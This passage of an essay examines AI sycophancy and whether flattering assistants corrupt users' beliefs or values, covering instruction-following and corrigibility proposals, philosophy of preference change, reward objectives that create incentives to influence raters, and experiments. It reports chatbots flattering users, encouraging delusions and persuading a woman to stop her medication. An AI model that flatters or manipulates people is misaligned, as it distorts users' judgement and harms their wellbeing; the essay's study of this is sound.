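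Asking people more often would not remove the problem, because a question can itself be an input that someone is unable to handle safely. Dai expected this to paralyse a very cautious AI, or lead it to make many poor choices that merely looked safe. A less cautious one might corrupt its user despite trying hard not to. Shah proposed gradually expanding what AIs do, so that people have time to work out what they want before approving anything drastic. He thought the problem mainly required people to be cautious and to coordinate, and he was weakly optimistic that they would. Dai thought such coordination would most likely fail.

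The training of commercial assistants draws on the judgement of ordinary users rather than idealised humans, and flattery may already have affected that judgement. Yet ordinary users also complained about the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's staff acted on their complaints. Real people can therefore do some of what Christiano wanted idealised people to do, at least when the fault is obvious.

Neither Shah nor Christiano denied that human safety problems exist. Christiano disagreed mildly about how much they mattered relative to other work, and thought his own time was better spent making AIs try to do what people want. Shah suggested that researchers who improve safety step by step, as AI grows more capable, could leave these problems to the future. Wei Dai answered that those researchers should at least acknowledge them. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai later criticised early safety researchers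 for not stressing that alignment might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause in AI development.

### What the worriers have written since 2025

Some writers who share the concern have since applied it to assistants. *Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm* describes chatbots that encourage delusions, and a companion from Elon Musk's company xAI whose instructions tell it to be extremely jealous. The essay presents these as a success of training in one important sense, because the models give people what they want, as addictive games and cults do. This is close to Dai's route of irresistible options. It is also a good reason not to treat sycophancy simply as a malfunction, though people can want something in this sense and still wish they didn't.

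*AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects press reports of harm. In one, a woman had been managing her schizophrenia until ChatGPT convinced her that the diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication, which sent her into crisis. The supplement does not claim that current models have a mature, strategic preference for affirming users, only that they show local behaviour that pushes that way. Cases like hers are grave, but on this account ChatGPT changed her belief about her illness. They are evidence of belief corruption, and showing that people's values had changed too would take more information about them.

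Others suspect that any reinforcement learning on human responses leads directly to sycophancy, manipulation and AI-induced delusions. That is probably too simple, because Sharma and colleagues found a lot of sycophancy before such training began.

Wei Dai's list from November 2025 still includes distributional shift, corruption by power, and AI manipulating people, intentionally or not, but it does not mention sycophancy. In a comment the same month, he criticised alignment researchers who ignore how AIs should help people think about their values. He believes they are in effect assuming noncognitivism, an ethical theory that he takes to imply that people cannot be wrong about their values. An assistant that endorsed whatever its users cared about would do little harm if that assumption were true, but if it is false, the assistant would leave users' moral errors in place and make users more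 confident in those errors.

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) is about problems that company leaders and governments find hard to see or understand. It predicts that leaders will hold an AI back while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but release it if the only unsolved problems are ones they don't recognise. OpenAI's conduct suggests that this is too hopeful about the problems leaders understand, since the company restored a version of GPT-4o that Altman had already called too sycophantic. Flattery is now visible and OpenAI has tests for it, but the company has published no comparable test for slow changes in what users care about. It could therefore train away all the flattery it can measure without learning whether those changes had stopped.

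## The case that sycophancy is a correctable fault

The idea that an assistant's job is to do what people tell it suggests a more hopeful view of flattery than Wei Dai's. An assistant that praises a plan when its user wanted an honest opinion has done that job badly, and people can correct it much as they would correct an employee. On this view, sycophancy is a fault in how developers have trained their models, and it gives no reason to think that serving people's wishes must damage their values.

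### From approval to instructions

Paul Christiano proposed a forerunner of this idea, the approval-directed agent, before ChatGPT existed. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no goal of its own for how the world should turn out. Christiano thought this would make mistakes milder. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it, but if Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would merely do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice.

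In this proposal, approval means a considered judgement. Christiano suggested asking what Hugh would say after a few hours of thought, and worried that much longer reflection might change Hugh's priorities. Commercial training often relies on quicker judgements, such as a thumbs-up given in a second. Christiano also saw that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he misunderstood them, and that an agent built to maximise his approval might find those actions. He suggested that Hugh's approval should also govern the agent's internal reasoning, since Hugh would not approve of the agent searching for his mistakes.

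Seth Herd's version, set out in 2024 in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, replaces approval with instructions. Herd wants the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take commands from its principal, the person or group in charge of it. It would learn what people usually mean by their words but would not try to work out what they want deep down. Herd would not even give it the goal of being helpful, because the AI would then decide what counts as help. One commenter added that this design is likely for commercial reasons, because customers will pay for an AI that does what they personally want, and few will pay for one that does whatever is best for humanity.

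In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd gives four reasons to expect developers to build AI that follows instructions. It is the default approach if AGI arrives soon. It keeps the people who build the AI in control. It gives them some chance to correct early mistakes. The reason most relevant to flattery is that they can also order the AI to be honest and to help with its own alignment.

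Herd calls the method "do what I mean and check". A good employee preparing a report for the first time confirms which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. Even an employee who is sure that the boss privately wants a holiday asks before clearing the boss's calendar. An AI would likewise say how it understands an instruction, predict the main effects of carrying it out, and wait for agreement before doing anything consequential. Its developers would also ask it how it would interpret various commands, and ask again as it became more capable.

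The checks matter because models still misunderstand people. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models grasped what people meant more than 90% of the time, but a year later he wrote that failing to follow instructions even once in a thousand times seemed far too often to be safe. He argues that an imperfect start may be enough. If an AI roughly tries to do as it is told and roughly understands "tell the truth", people can use its answers to find and fix its remaining faults. He accepts that this fails if the AI is deceiving them from the start.

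### Flattery as disobedience

Herd was writing about AGI, but his reasoning also applies to present-day assistants. Someone who wants the truth and gets praise has not got what they asked for. Training on expressed approval rewards pleasing people, which is different from following their instructions. A defender of instruction-following can therefore argue that sycophancy shows developers have failed to train assistants to follow instructions, and that the remedy is to train them to do so better.

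The defender can add that people can still complain to an assistant that follows instructions. Suppose a developer instead gave an AI a fixed idea of what is good for people, and that idea mistakenly included constant reassurance. The AI would have a reason to keep reassuring people who asked it to stop, whereas an assistant that follows instructions should stop when told to.

How far this argument applies depends on what the user has asked for. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each complain to an assistant that their brother does nothing for their father. In each case, the details suggest that the brother may be paying some of the bills.

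Anna asks the assistant to say plainly whether she is being unfair. If it tells her she is right and leaves out the bills, it has disobeyed her. Anna, or a developer reviewing the conversation, can call the answer wrong by pointing to her instruction, without a theory of what is good for her. The argument that sycophancy is a correctable fault succeeds in her case because the assistant must be candid to obey her.

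However, asking for candour may not be enough to get it. A commenter on Herd's 2024 essay warned that people rating answers during training will upvote what they want to hear even when they have asked for the truth. The resulting model would give Anna a pleasing answer and present it as honest, and she might not be able to tell. The model would still have failed to follow her instruction, so developers who aim at instruction-following would have a reason to fix the problem.

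Ben tells his story without giving an instruction, so the assistant has to infer what he wants. It could ask whether he would like an opinion or just wants to be heard. That would probably work, though people tire of questions. A developer could also decide in advance, as OpenAI does by making its models avoid sycophancy by default. Ben then gets a candid answer because the company thinks users should have one, not because of anything he said.

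Readers of *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* argued about how much an AI can infer in such cases. One thought that perfect instruction-following would amount to sharing the person's values, since the AI must know what the person means. Another replied that people's wishes conflict, as when someone keeps trying and failing to quit smoking. An observer could treat either the smoking or the attempts to quit as the mistake. Ben may want both comfort tonight and a good relationship with his brother, and he has not said which matters more. Herd answered that an instruction-following AI can tolerate this uncertainty, because Ben can specify as much as he likes and the AI can keep asking.

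Carla says she has heard enough about her brother's side and wants the assistant to back her up. Asking whether she means it does not help, because she says yes. The assistant's answer is still sycophantic, since it agrees with her more than the facts warrant. The argument fails in Carla's case because an assistant can follow her instructions perfectly and still flatter her.

A defender might reply that Carla is entitled to one-sided support, which people often want for good reasons, such as rehearsing an argument. This is reasonable if the wish is her own. But if months of flattery gave her a taste for agreement, obeying her strengthens the change that critics fear. The developer could instead forbid the assistant to agree, since OpenAI ranks its own rules above users' instructions. That would prevent the flattery, but it would overrule Carla for her own good, which instruction-following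 was supposed to avoid.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that an AI's only goal should be to help its principal understand, guide and correct it. Such an AI would accept shutdown or new goals without resisting, deceiving or manipulating anyone. It would also volunteer information about its own possible flaws, which a merely obedient AI might keep to itself until asked. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued separately that obedience alone does not rule out manipulation, because there are usually many ways to carry out an instruction or check what it means, and an AI could choose the one most likely to change the person's mind.

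Potham and Harms teach the idea through short stories, each labelled to show whether the AI behaved correctly. In one, the principal gets drunk every Friday. The AI considers giving him a drug, secretly or openly, that would end his desire to drink, and expects that he would be glad afterwards. The correct choice is to suggest that he stop, offer him the drug, and accept his refusal. This standard is much stricter than expressed approval, because his later gratitude would not excuse a change made without his consent.

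The proposal would exclude most unrequested flattery. The stories treat honesty as part of corrigibility, because a person with false information is less able to correct mistakes. But they also require obedience, even when the principal orders a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust. An AI that refuses and offers accurate history instead has behaved incorrectly. By the same standard, an AI with Carla as its principal might warn her that she could be wrong about her brother, but it would have to agree with her if she insisted.

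Carla might not be the principal anyway. Potham and Harms imagine a principal who tells the AI how to treat other people, for example to be honest with users. A company could be that principal, and the AI's treatment of customers would then depend on the company's instructions. In another of the stories, the AI correctly obeys an instruction to photograph strangers without their consent. If an AI were perfectly corrigible to a company that wanted more daily users, it could flatter users when the company told it to.

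Gradual change is a further difficulty. In one of Harms's earlier stories, a man who used to exercise and spend time outdoors becomes sedentary as his AI takes over the physical work. The AI attends to each task separately and mentions the pattern only once he is less healthy and less happy. Harms lists this as a downside of corrigibility. If Anna's assistant gradually taught her to treat every grievance as self-respect, the harm would build up similarly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* recommends that AIs reliably reject rogue actions, but an AI that did so might still harm Anna in this way, because no single compliment to her would look like a rogue action.

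Harms tried to define manipulation mathematically, starting from a definition of power. In his example, Queen Alice has power over her dinner if her servants bring whatever she orders. If they instead read her body language and always bring her favourite dish, regardless of her order, she has no power, even though she gets the dish she likes more often. An assistant that learns what pleases people and ignores what they ask for resembles the servants who read her body language.

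His formula for corrigibility multiplied two numbers. One was how much the AI increased a person's power, compared with doing nothing. The other was how closely the person's likely values matched what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). An AI that added ten units of power but reduced the match to 0.5 would score 5, while one that added six units without affecting the person's values would score 6. The formula therefore discouraged brainwashing, but it equally discouraged a conversation about the history of philosophy, which might also change someone's values.

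Wei Dai objected that Harms relied on a notion of manipulation that nobody understood well, and saw essentially no progress in understanding it over the years. Harms agreed that his measure was obviously inadequate. In 2025 he abandoned the formula after finding that its definition of power could reward an AI for making the universe as terrible as possible, but he still considers corrigibility the best available target.

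Another critic explained why a rough notion of manipulation may not be enough. An AI that sees manipulation too readily will dismiss its principal's genuine changes of mind and stop accepting correction, while one that misses some kinds could use them on the principal. Herd is less worried, because he thinks language models already understand the word "manipulation" well enough to obey an instruction to avoid it. Models may well recognise plain cases, but people disagree about the subtle ones, including many that involve praise. Evidence could narrow this dispute, but Harms told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially nobody had tested his proposal in practice.

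### The quick rollback as evidence

Instruction-following is supposed to leave people able to notice a fault and remove it. The best real example for its defenders is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days of its release, after people noticed its flattery. The model did nothing to prevent the withdrawal.

However, instructing the model through a new system prompt was only a stopgap. The episode is therefore better evidence that companies can correct their products than that users can correct an assistant by telling it to be candid.

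Critics can answer that people noticed the flattery because it was crude. Those who complained still had enough judgement to find the praise absurd, and anyone who believed it had no reason to complain. If flattery weakens judgement, it will also reduce complaints, so developers may correct it fastest where it does the least harm. Gradual flattery might never cause a burst of complaints, so a record of quick rollbacks is little evidence of whether it is common or rare.

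This reply also has a weakness, because critics could use it to explain away any successful correction. They would need to show that flattery does weaken people's judgement, and the rollback provides no evidence of that. The rollback does show that noticing a fault is not always enough to fix it, since OpenAI went back to a version that Altman had already found too sycophantic.

The defenders have a harder time explaining the return of GPT-4o in August 2025. To the extent that the customers who asked for it missed its flattery rather than its other qualities, they were asking for the same thing as Carla, and the company gave it to them.

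### Relying on people's judgement

Herd concedes much of the critics' point. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* he writes that instruction-following ties AGI safety to "notoriously unreliable systems: humans". An AI could faithfully follow its instructions even if they were foolish, malicious or accidentally catastrophic. He thinks Harms's proposal shares this weakness. Herd and Dai both describe ways a faithful AI ends up with bad instructions. Herd mainly fears that people will use AGI to seize power, whereas Dai's human safety problems concern failures in the judgement of people who may mean well.

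In 2024 Herd hoped that people in charge of AGI would make better decisions with advice from increasingly wise AIs. The commenter who had warned about upvotes doubted this, and argued that an order to tell the truth will not help people who do not want to hear it, especially on questions such as which politician to elect, where no quick result shows who was right. If training did produce a truthful AI, these people could easily rationalise distrusting it on those subjects, or switch to a competitor's product that told them what they wanted to hear.

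Herd replied that he was assuming a few fairly sensible people would control the most capable systems. The public would get only limited versions, and he thought the commenter's objections would apply mainly to those. This may answer the objections to his argument about AGI, but it doesn't answer them for ordinary assistants, where researchers have found sycophancy.

A reader of Herd's 2025 post argued that AIs will soon need to weigh how a request affects other people, and that this requires them to understand and apply human values. In Carla's case, an assistant that gave her brother's interests some weight would have a reason to mention the bills. Herd accepted that developers might combine instruction-following with values in this way, but he expected them to keep instructions dominant because an AI that acted mainly on its own values would be harder to correct.

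Herd sees instruction-following as a stepping stone that has to work only until people can use an obedient AGI to solve value alignment. During that period, they would have to judge the AI's proposals about what human values are and which of them to build into its successors. These questions have no quick answers, and the commenter expected people to reward an AI for agreeing with them on such questions. Developers would therefore need to correct sycophancy before relying on the AI's advice, while their own judgement was still good enough to recognise it.

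## The case that a changed preference need not be a corrupted one

People's values change throughout their lives, and usually nobody objects. A friend may talk someone out of a grudge, or a teacher may give a student a taste for mathematics. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that such changes happen to nearly everyone, gradually or abruptly, and can come from outside or within. If outside influence were enough to corrupt a value, hardly anyone would have an uncorrupted one. So someone could accept that AI will change what people care about, as Wei Dai fears, and still ask why that is a harm.

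Some AI products are meant to change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, mention tutoring programs and therapy chatbots, which may benefit people mainly by influencing them. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem* that AI should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Applying that rule requires a way to tell the two apart. Philosophers have looked for one in the person's view before the change, their view afterwards, and how the change came about.

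### Endorsement by the earlier self

The simplest test is whether the person wanted to change. People have desires about their own desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to determine what he does. Christian Rostbøll contrasts this man with another of Frankfurt's addicts, the "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt (2005) later described how people notice what they feel, approve or disapprove of it, and want to stay as they are or become different.

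An AI that helped the unwilling addict lose his craving would change a preference without corrupting anything. Cases like his are probably common. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asked roughly 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, and 70% said they did.

Anna's case is different. At first she cares about being fair to her brother Tom and does not want to stop. If an assistant praises her grievances until she stops caring, it fails this test.

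But the test also rules out changes that seem harmless. Sunstein imagines a man called Jonathan who likes talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings put him off, though he never asked to change, and afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Someone who moves abroad and gradually comes to share the new country's values is a clearer example, because the warnings may only have corrected Jonathan's beliefs about the danger.

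An assistant that held people to their earlier values could also do damage. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose assistants keep a running record of their values. At each step, the assistant moves its user's values a fixed fraction of the way back towards the record. When circumstances change, this pull can leave people with values that no longer suit their lives, a result called value lock-in. The simulated users may keep trusting the assistant, because trust in this model depends only on how closely the assistant matches them. The simulation assumes the pull, so it is not evidence that real assistants have this effect.

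Another objection is that second-order desires may themselves come from a bad influence. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of that disobedient feeling. If an assistant helped her lose it, her earlier self would fully approve. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she trusted her dislike of the dishes and questioned her wish to be obedient.

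### Endorsement by the later self

One could instead ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar standard for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. By their standard, a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Sunstein admits that this phrase leaves open whether people should judge before the nudge or after it. If the nudge creates the preference, they may approve of whatever happens. His example is Mary, who is content with a cheap health plan when automatically enrolled in it, and would have been just as content if enrolled in an expensive one. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard may give no single answer for life-changing experiences, since people might be happy either way.

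An assistant that flatters people successfully will tend to pass this test. Once Anna no longer cares about being fair to Tom, she may be glad that she has stopped feeling guilty. Sunstein is also uncomfortable with this kind of approval, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is happy to have his craving. T. M. Scanlon explains that on Frankfurt's account even this man lacks free will, because the desire he acts on only happens to be one he wants to act on.

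Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, gives a reason to distrust later approval. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from him would do him no harm. But he thinks them sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such a preference adaptive. A company that gave its users a taste for flattery, and then cited that taste as its reason for flattering them, would be making a similar mistake.

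Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets Thaler and Sunstein's standard as a question about an idealised later self with all the relevant evidence, ample time and no irrational habits of thought. This version would detect belief corruption but could miss preference corruption. If Anna no longer cared about fairness, she might be just as glad even with better information and clearer reasoning.

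The values Anna would hold after careful thought raise the same difficulty, because they might depend on whether she began thinking before or after the assistant changed her. If the two sets of values differed, someone would have to decide which Anna to trust, and being well informed would not settle the question.

Pettigrew describes a case in which requiring approval both before and after a change fails. Someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. Becoming a parent would lower those figures to 12 and 8. This person would prefer parenthood at both times, but would end up with a life they valued at 12 when they could have kept one they valued at 120. Pettigrew therefore treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and averages their valuations. If the present self has three times the weight of the future one, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12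 = 99, which is less than the childless life's 120.

### How the change came about

Elster's example of the fox gives some reason to consider how a preference formed as well as whether anyone approves of it. Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit what they can have. Colburn argues that adaptive preferences are worse because they involve covert influence, in which the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. Forming a preference unconsciously is not enough to make it suspect, since people do not consciously decide to be hungry or tired.

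Ammann judges a change in a person by how far they direct it and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, but only Daniel directed the change. Finley's case is less clear. A video site keeps recommending clips about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to love jazz, and the company's commercial interests probably shaped the recommendations.

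Anna's case is close to Finley's. She chose to talk to the assistant and could stop at any time. But she never asked to care less about Tom, and whenever she had doubts that might have made her stop, the assistant reassured her. By Ammann's standard, the change is at least partly illegitimate. Colburn's standard might be more lenient towards users who know that assistants flatter and enjoy it anyway, because the influence is not covert.

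One reader objected that people adopt the values of each new social group by playing along until they sincerely hold them. Few people direct this process, so a strict version of Ammann's test would classify much of ordinary social life as illegitimate. Children don't choose their upbringing either, and Ammann leaves parenting and education for later work.

Consent can also be too weak a safeguard. The same reader mentions a thought experiment in which a peaceful man can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him 1% more like a mass murderer. Taking it makes him more willing to take the next. He agrees to every pill, and could eventually become someone he would once have feared. Flattery could work similarly if each compliment made the next more welcome.

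### A model in which the ratings can change

Carroll and colleagues expressed these questions mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with some probability. A fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step, and the goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

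The new model adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), so the same person can give the same step different scores at different times. The system's actions can change θ as well as s. A training objective must therefore specify which of the person's possible ratings count.

An objective creates an influence incentive if a system scores higher by changing the person who rates it. Formally, every optimal policy under the objective makes the person's preferences, θ, develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. The definition doesn't require any intention to manipulate, and it covers good influence as well as bad.

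Suppose a user talks to an assistant over eleven periods. At first, the user gives a candid answer 3 points and a flattering one 2. After one period of flattery, the user gives flattery 5 points from then on. If answers are scored by the user's ratings at the time, constant flattery totals 2 + 10 × 5 = 52 and constant candour totals 11 × 3 = 33. This objective creates an incentive to flatter someone who originally preferred candour. If answers are scored by the user's first ratings, flattery totals only 22 and candour still totals 33.

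Using first ratings fails people who want to change. A second user rates pop music 2 and opera 1, but asks the assistant for help learning to love opera. By first ratings, eleven periods of pop score 22 and eleven of opera score 11, so the assistant should keep playing pop, even though this would prevent the growth the user asked for.

Now suppose that one period of opera would raise its rating to 4. Using ratings at the time, opera has the higher total, 41 to 22. Each rating in this example is one point lower than its counterpart in the flattery example. Under any rule that only compares totals, either both changes are therefore acceptable or neither is, although most people would welcome one and object to the other. Carroll and colleagues similarly found that changing the story behind an example, without changing its mathematics, could make an influence seem desirable.

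The request to learn about opera expresses a second-order desire, which the model doesn't explicitly represent. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate changes in themselves as well as outcomes. If the second user also gave 15 points to becoming an opera lover, opera would win by 26 to 22 even under the user's initial ratings.

They compare eight objectives. The table applies each to the two examples, assuming that without the AI's influence the users would have kept preferring candour and pop.

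| Objective | Which ratings count | Flattery or candour | Opera or pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person gives at each moment | Flattery, 52 to 33 | Opera, 41 to 22 |
| Final reward | Those of the person at the end, applied to every period | Flattery, 55 to 33 | Opera, 44 to 22 |
| Initial reward | Those of the person at the start | Candour, 33 to 22 | Pop, 22 to 11 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Candour, 33 to 22 | Pop, 22 to 11 |
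| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, with influence on them forbidden | Candour | Pop |
| Myopic reward | Only the current period's | Candour | Pop |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every possible version of the person, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Candour | Pop |

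Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates his first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's rating at the time, converting him produces a positive total within three steps. If the AI first meets Bob when he is already a believer, an AI following the initial-reward objective keeps him one and would convert him again if he recovered.

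An AI that scores outcomes by people's initial ratings can also push them into something they will hate. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one, he dislikes the life. The AI would still urge him to carry on because of his initial ratings.

Shortening the period over which a system adds up rewards is not a general solution either. In the flattery example, candour earns more than flattery over one period (3 to 2) but less over two (6 to 7), so a short-sighted system would stay candid. But a short-sighted system has more reason to use clickbait, because a misleading headline earns a click now and loses the reader's trust later.

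ParetoUD, one of the researchers' proposals, avoids these harms by allowing only actions that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case and some others, that leaves inaction as the only option. Privileged reward could in principle allow opera and rule out flattery if the chosen ratings came from the person's reflective values, but someone would still have to decide what those are.

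Pettigrew's averaging does not separate the two cases either. The user's earlier self values eleven periods of flattery at 22, and the flattered self values them at 55. If the earlier self has three-quarters of the weight, the average is 30.25, just below candour's 33. With equal weights it is 38.5, which is above candour. The result changes when the earlier self has two-thirds of the weight, as it does for opera. Flattery's average also rises the more it changes the user. If flattery had raised the user's rating of it to 8 per period, its average would have exceeded candour's even with three-quarters of the weight on the earlier self.

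These examples are deliberately simple: the designer knows all the ratings and can tell what would have happened without the AI. Carroll and colleagues think that assuming the ratings are known strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between them is difficult even then. They are still cautiously optimistic that assistants can be acceptable without a perfect objective, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

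### Which tests flattery would fail

A flattering assistant does best when users judge it by tastes it has given them, so it can pass the later self's test and score well on both real-time and final reward. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training from human feedback to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Whether such training actually teaches models to influence people is an empirical question.

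Whether an assistant passes the earlier self's test depends on the user. The assistant that wore down Anna's sense of fairness fails. An assistant that flattered Carla would pass if, before she ever used one, she wanted one-sided support against her brother and would have welcomed becoming more certain that she was right. So consent in advance does not guarantee that a change is good for the person or fair to others.

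The process test seems the most useful of the three for flattery, because it can distinguish cases that look identical in the ratings. The opera lover asked for the change, can see it happening and can stop it, while the flattered user didn't ask for it and may not notice it. But the test is also the vaguest, and developers can't count legitimate changes of value the way they count thumbs-up votes. It also doesn't settle whether developers should refuse to flatter an informed adult who enjoys it.

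Before applying any of these tests, one also needs to know whether the user's preferences have changed or only their beliefs. The variable θ includes both, so their rating of flattery might rise from 2 to 5 only because they have started to believe the praise.

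## Whether flattery changes beliefs or values

Talking to a sycophantic assistant can change a person's choices without changing what they care about. People who fear value corruption and people who see only a correctable fault can therefore accept the same experimental result but disagree about what it means.

### The apology example

Nina has quarrelled with her friend Ruth. Suppose an apology will save the friendship if Nina was at fault and achieve nothing if she wasn't. She will then apologise if the chance that she was at fault, multiplied by how much she values the friendship, is greater than how much she dislikes apologising. She puts the chance at 0.6, values the friendship at 10 and rates her dislike of apologising at 4, so she apologises, because 0.6 × 10 is 6, which is more than 4.

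Now suppose she first describes the quarrel to an assistant, which assures her that anyone would have reacted as she did. If this lowers her estimate of the chance to 0.3, she does not apologise, because 3 is less than 4. Ruth matters to her as much as before, so her values have not changed.

Flattery could also leave the estimate at 0.6 but gradually make Nina care less about friends who criticise her, until the friendship is worth only 5 to her. She again compares 3 with 4 and does not apologise, but this time because one of her values has changed.

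Nina's estimate can fall even if she isn't vain. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person grows surer of a false belief if they mistake agreeable replies for independent evidence. Nina starts with odds of 3 to 2 that she was at fault, a probability of 0.6. If she thinks the assistant's comments are 3.5 times as likely when she is in the right as when she is in the wrong, her odds fall to 3 to 7, a probability of 0.3. But a sycophantic assistant would have made those comments either way, so her estimate should have stayed at 0.6.

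Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 while an AI supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose the examples. Here the AI corrupted only beliefs, since people don't have values about number sequences.

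### Why choices and ratings cannot separate the two

Economists have faced this problem in interpreting the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, say $100, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, pointed out that a purely selfish proposer might also offer half. If each extra dollar offered raises the chance of acceptance by one percentage point, offering $50 maximises the proposer's own expected winnings. Manski worked through six combinations of motive and expectation, and four led to an even split.

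More observation would not necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even knowing how someone would act in every situation does not determine what they value. Any set of values fits the behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person reasons. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this, because an explanation that gives the person exactly opposite values can be about as simple. Nina may be silent because she treasures Ruth but reasons badly, or because she is indifferent to Ruth and reasons well. Choosing between these explanations requires assumptions about how people reason, which observation alone cannot supply.

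Manski's remedy was to ask people to state their beliefs as probabilities. This assumes that people can report their beliefs fairly accurately, which is a much weaker assumption than those needed to infer beliefs from choices.

Ratings are no more informative than choices, since Nina might give the assistant a thumbs-up in either version of the story. A single survey after the conversation can't show whether her answers changed. Experiments with a control group are more informative. Cheng and colleagues used one to show that flattery makes people more certain that they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. But a change in beliefs alone could explain both effects.

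### The belief-correction test

Nina's numbers make the rough test already applied to Anna more precise. The test is to correct the belief and see whether the person goes back to her original choice. If Nina's estimate returns to 0.6, she will apologise if she still values the friendship at 10, but not if she now values it at 5.

When correcting Nina's belief, researchers need to restore the estimate she would have held without the flattery, which they could learn from similar people who talked to a neutral assistant. If they instead convinced her that she was certainly at fault, she would apologise even if the friendship were worth only 5 to her, and they would miss the change in her values.

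They could also ask Nina how likely she would have to think it is that she was at fault before she would apologise. This threshold is how much she dislikes apologising divided by how much she values the friendship. If the dislike is 4, the threshold is 0.4 when she values the friendship at 10 and 0.8 when she values it at 5. Flattery that lowers only her estimate of the probability that she was at fault doesn't change the threshold. Flattery would raise the threshold if it made her value the friendship less or made apologising feel more humiliating. Both are changes in what she cares about, unless the added humiliation rests on another belief, such as that Ruth will gloat.

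Warning people that an assistant flatters is not enough to correct their beliefs. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right they thought they had been, so the experiment cannot show whether their values had changed.

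The closest thing to the test is a shopping experiment. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book, most of them with help from a chatbot that favoured certain titles. Participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books the system had been promoting and offered the choice again. Among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, so most who had kept it did so again. This doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot had changed their tastes. Some may have found a book they liked, and learning that a company promoted it doesn't show that it is bad.

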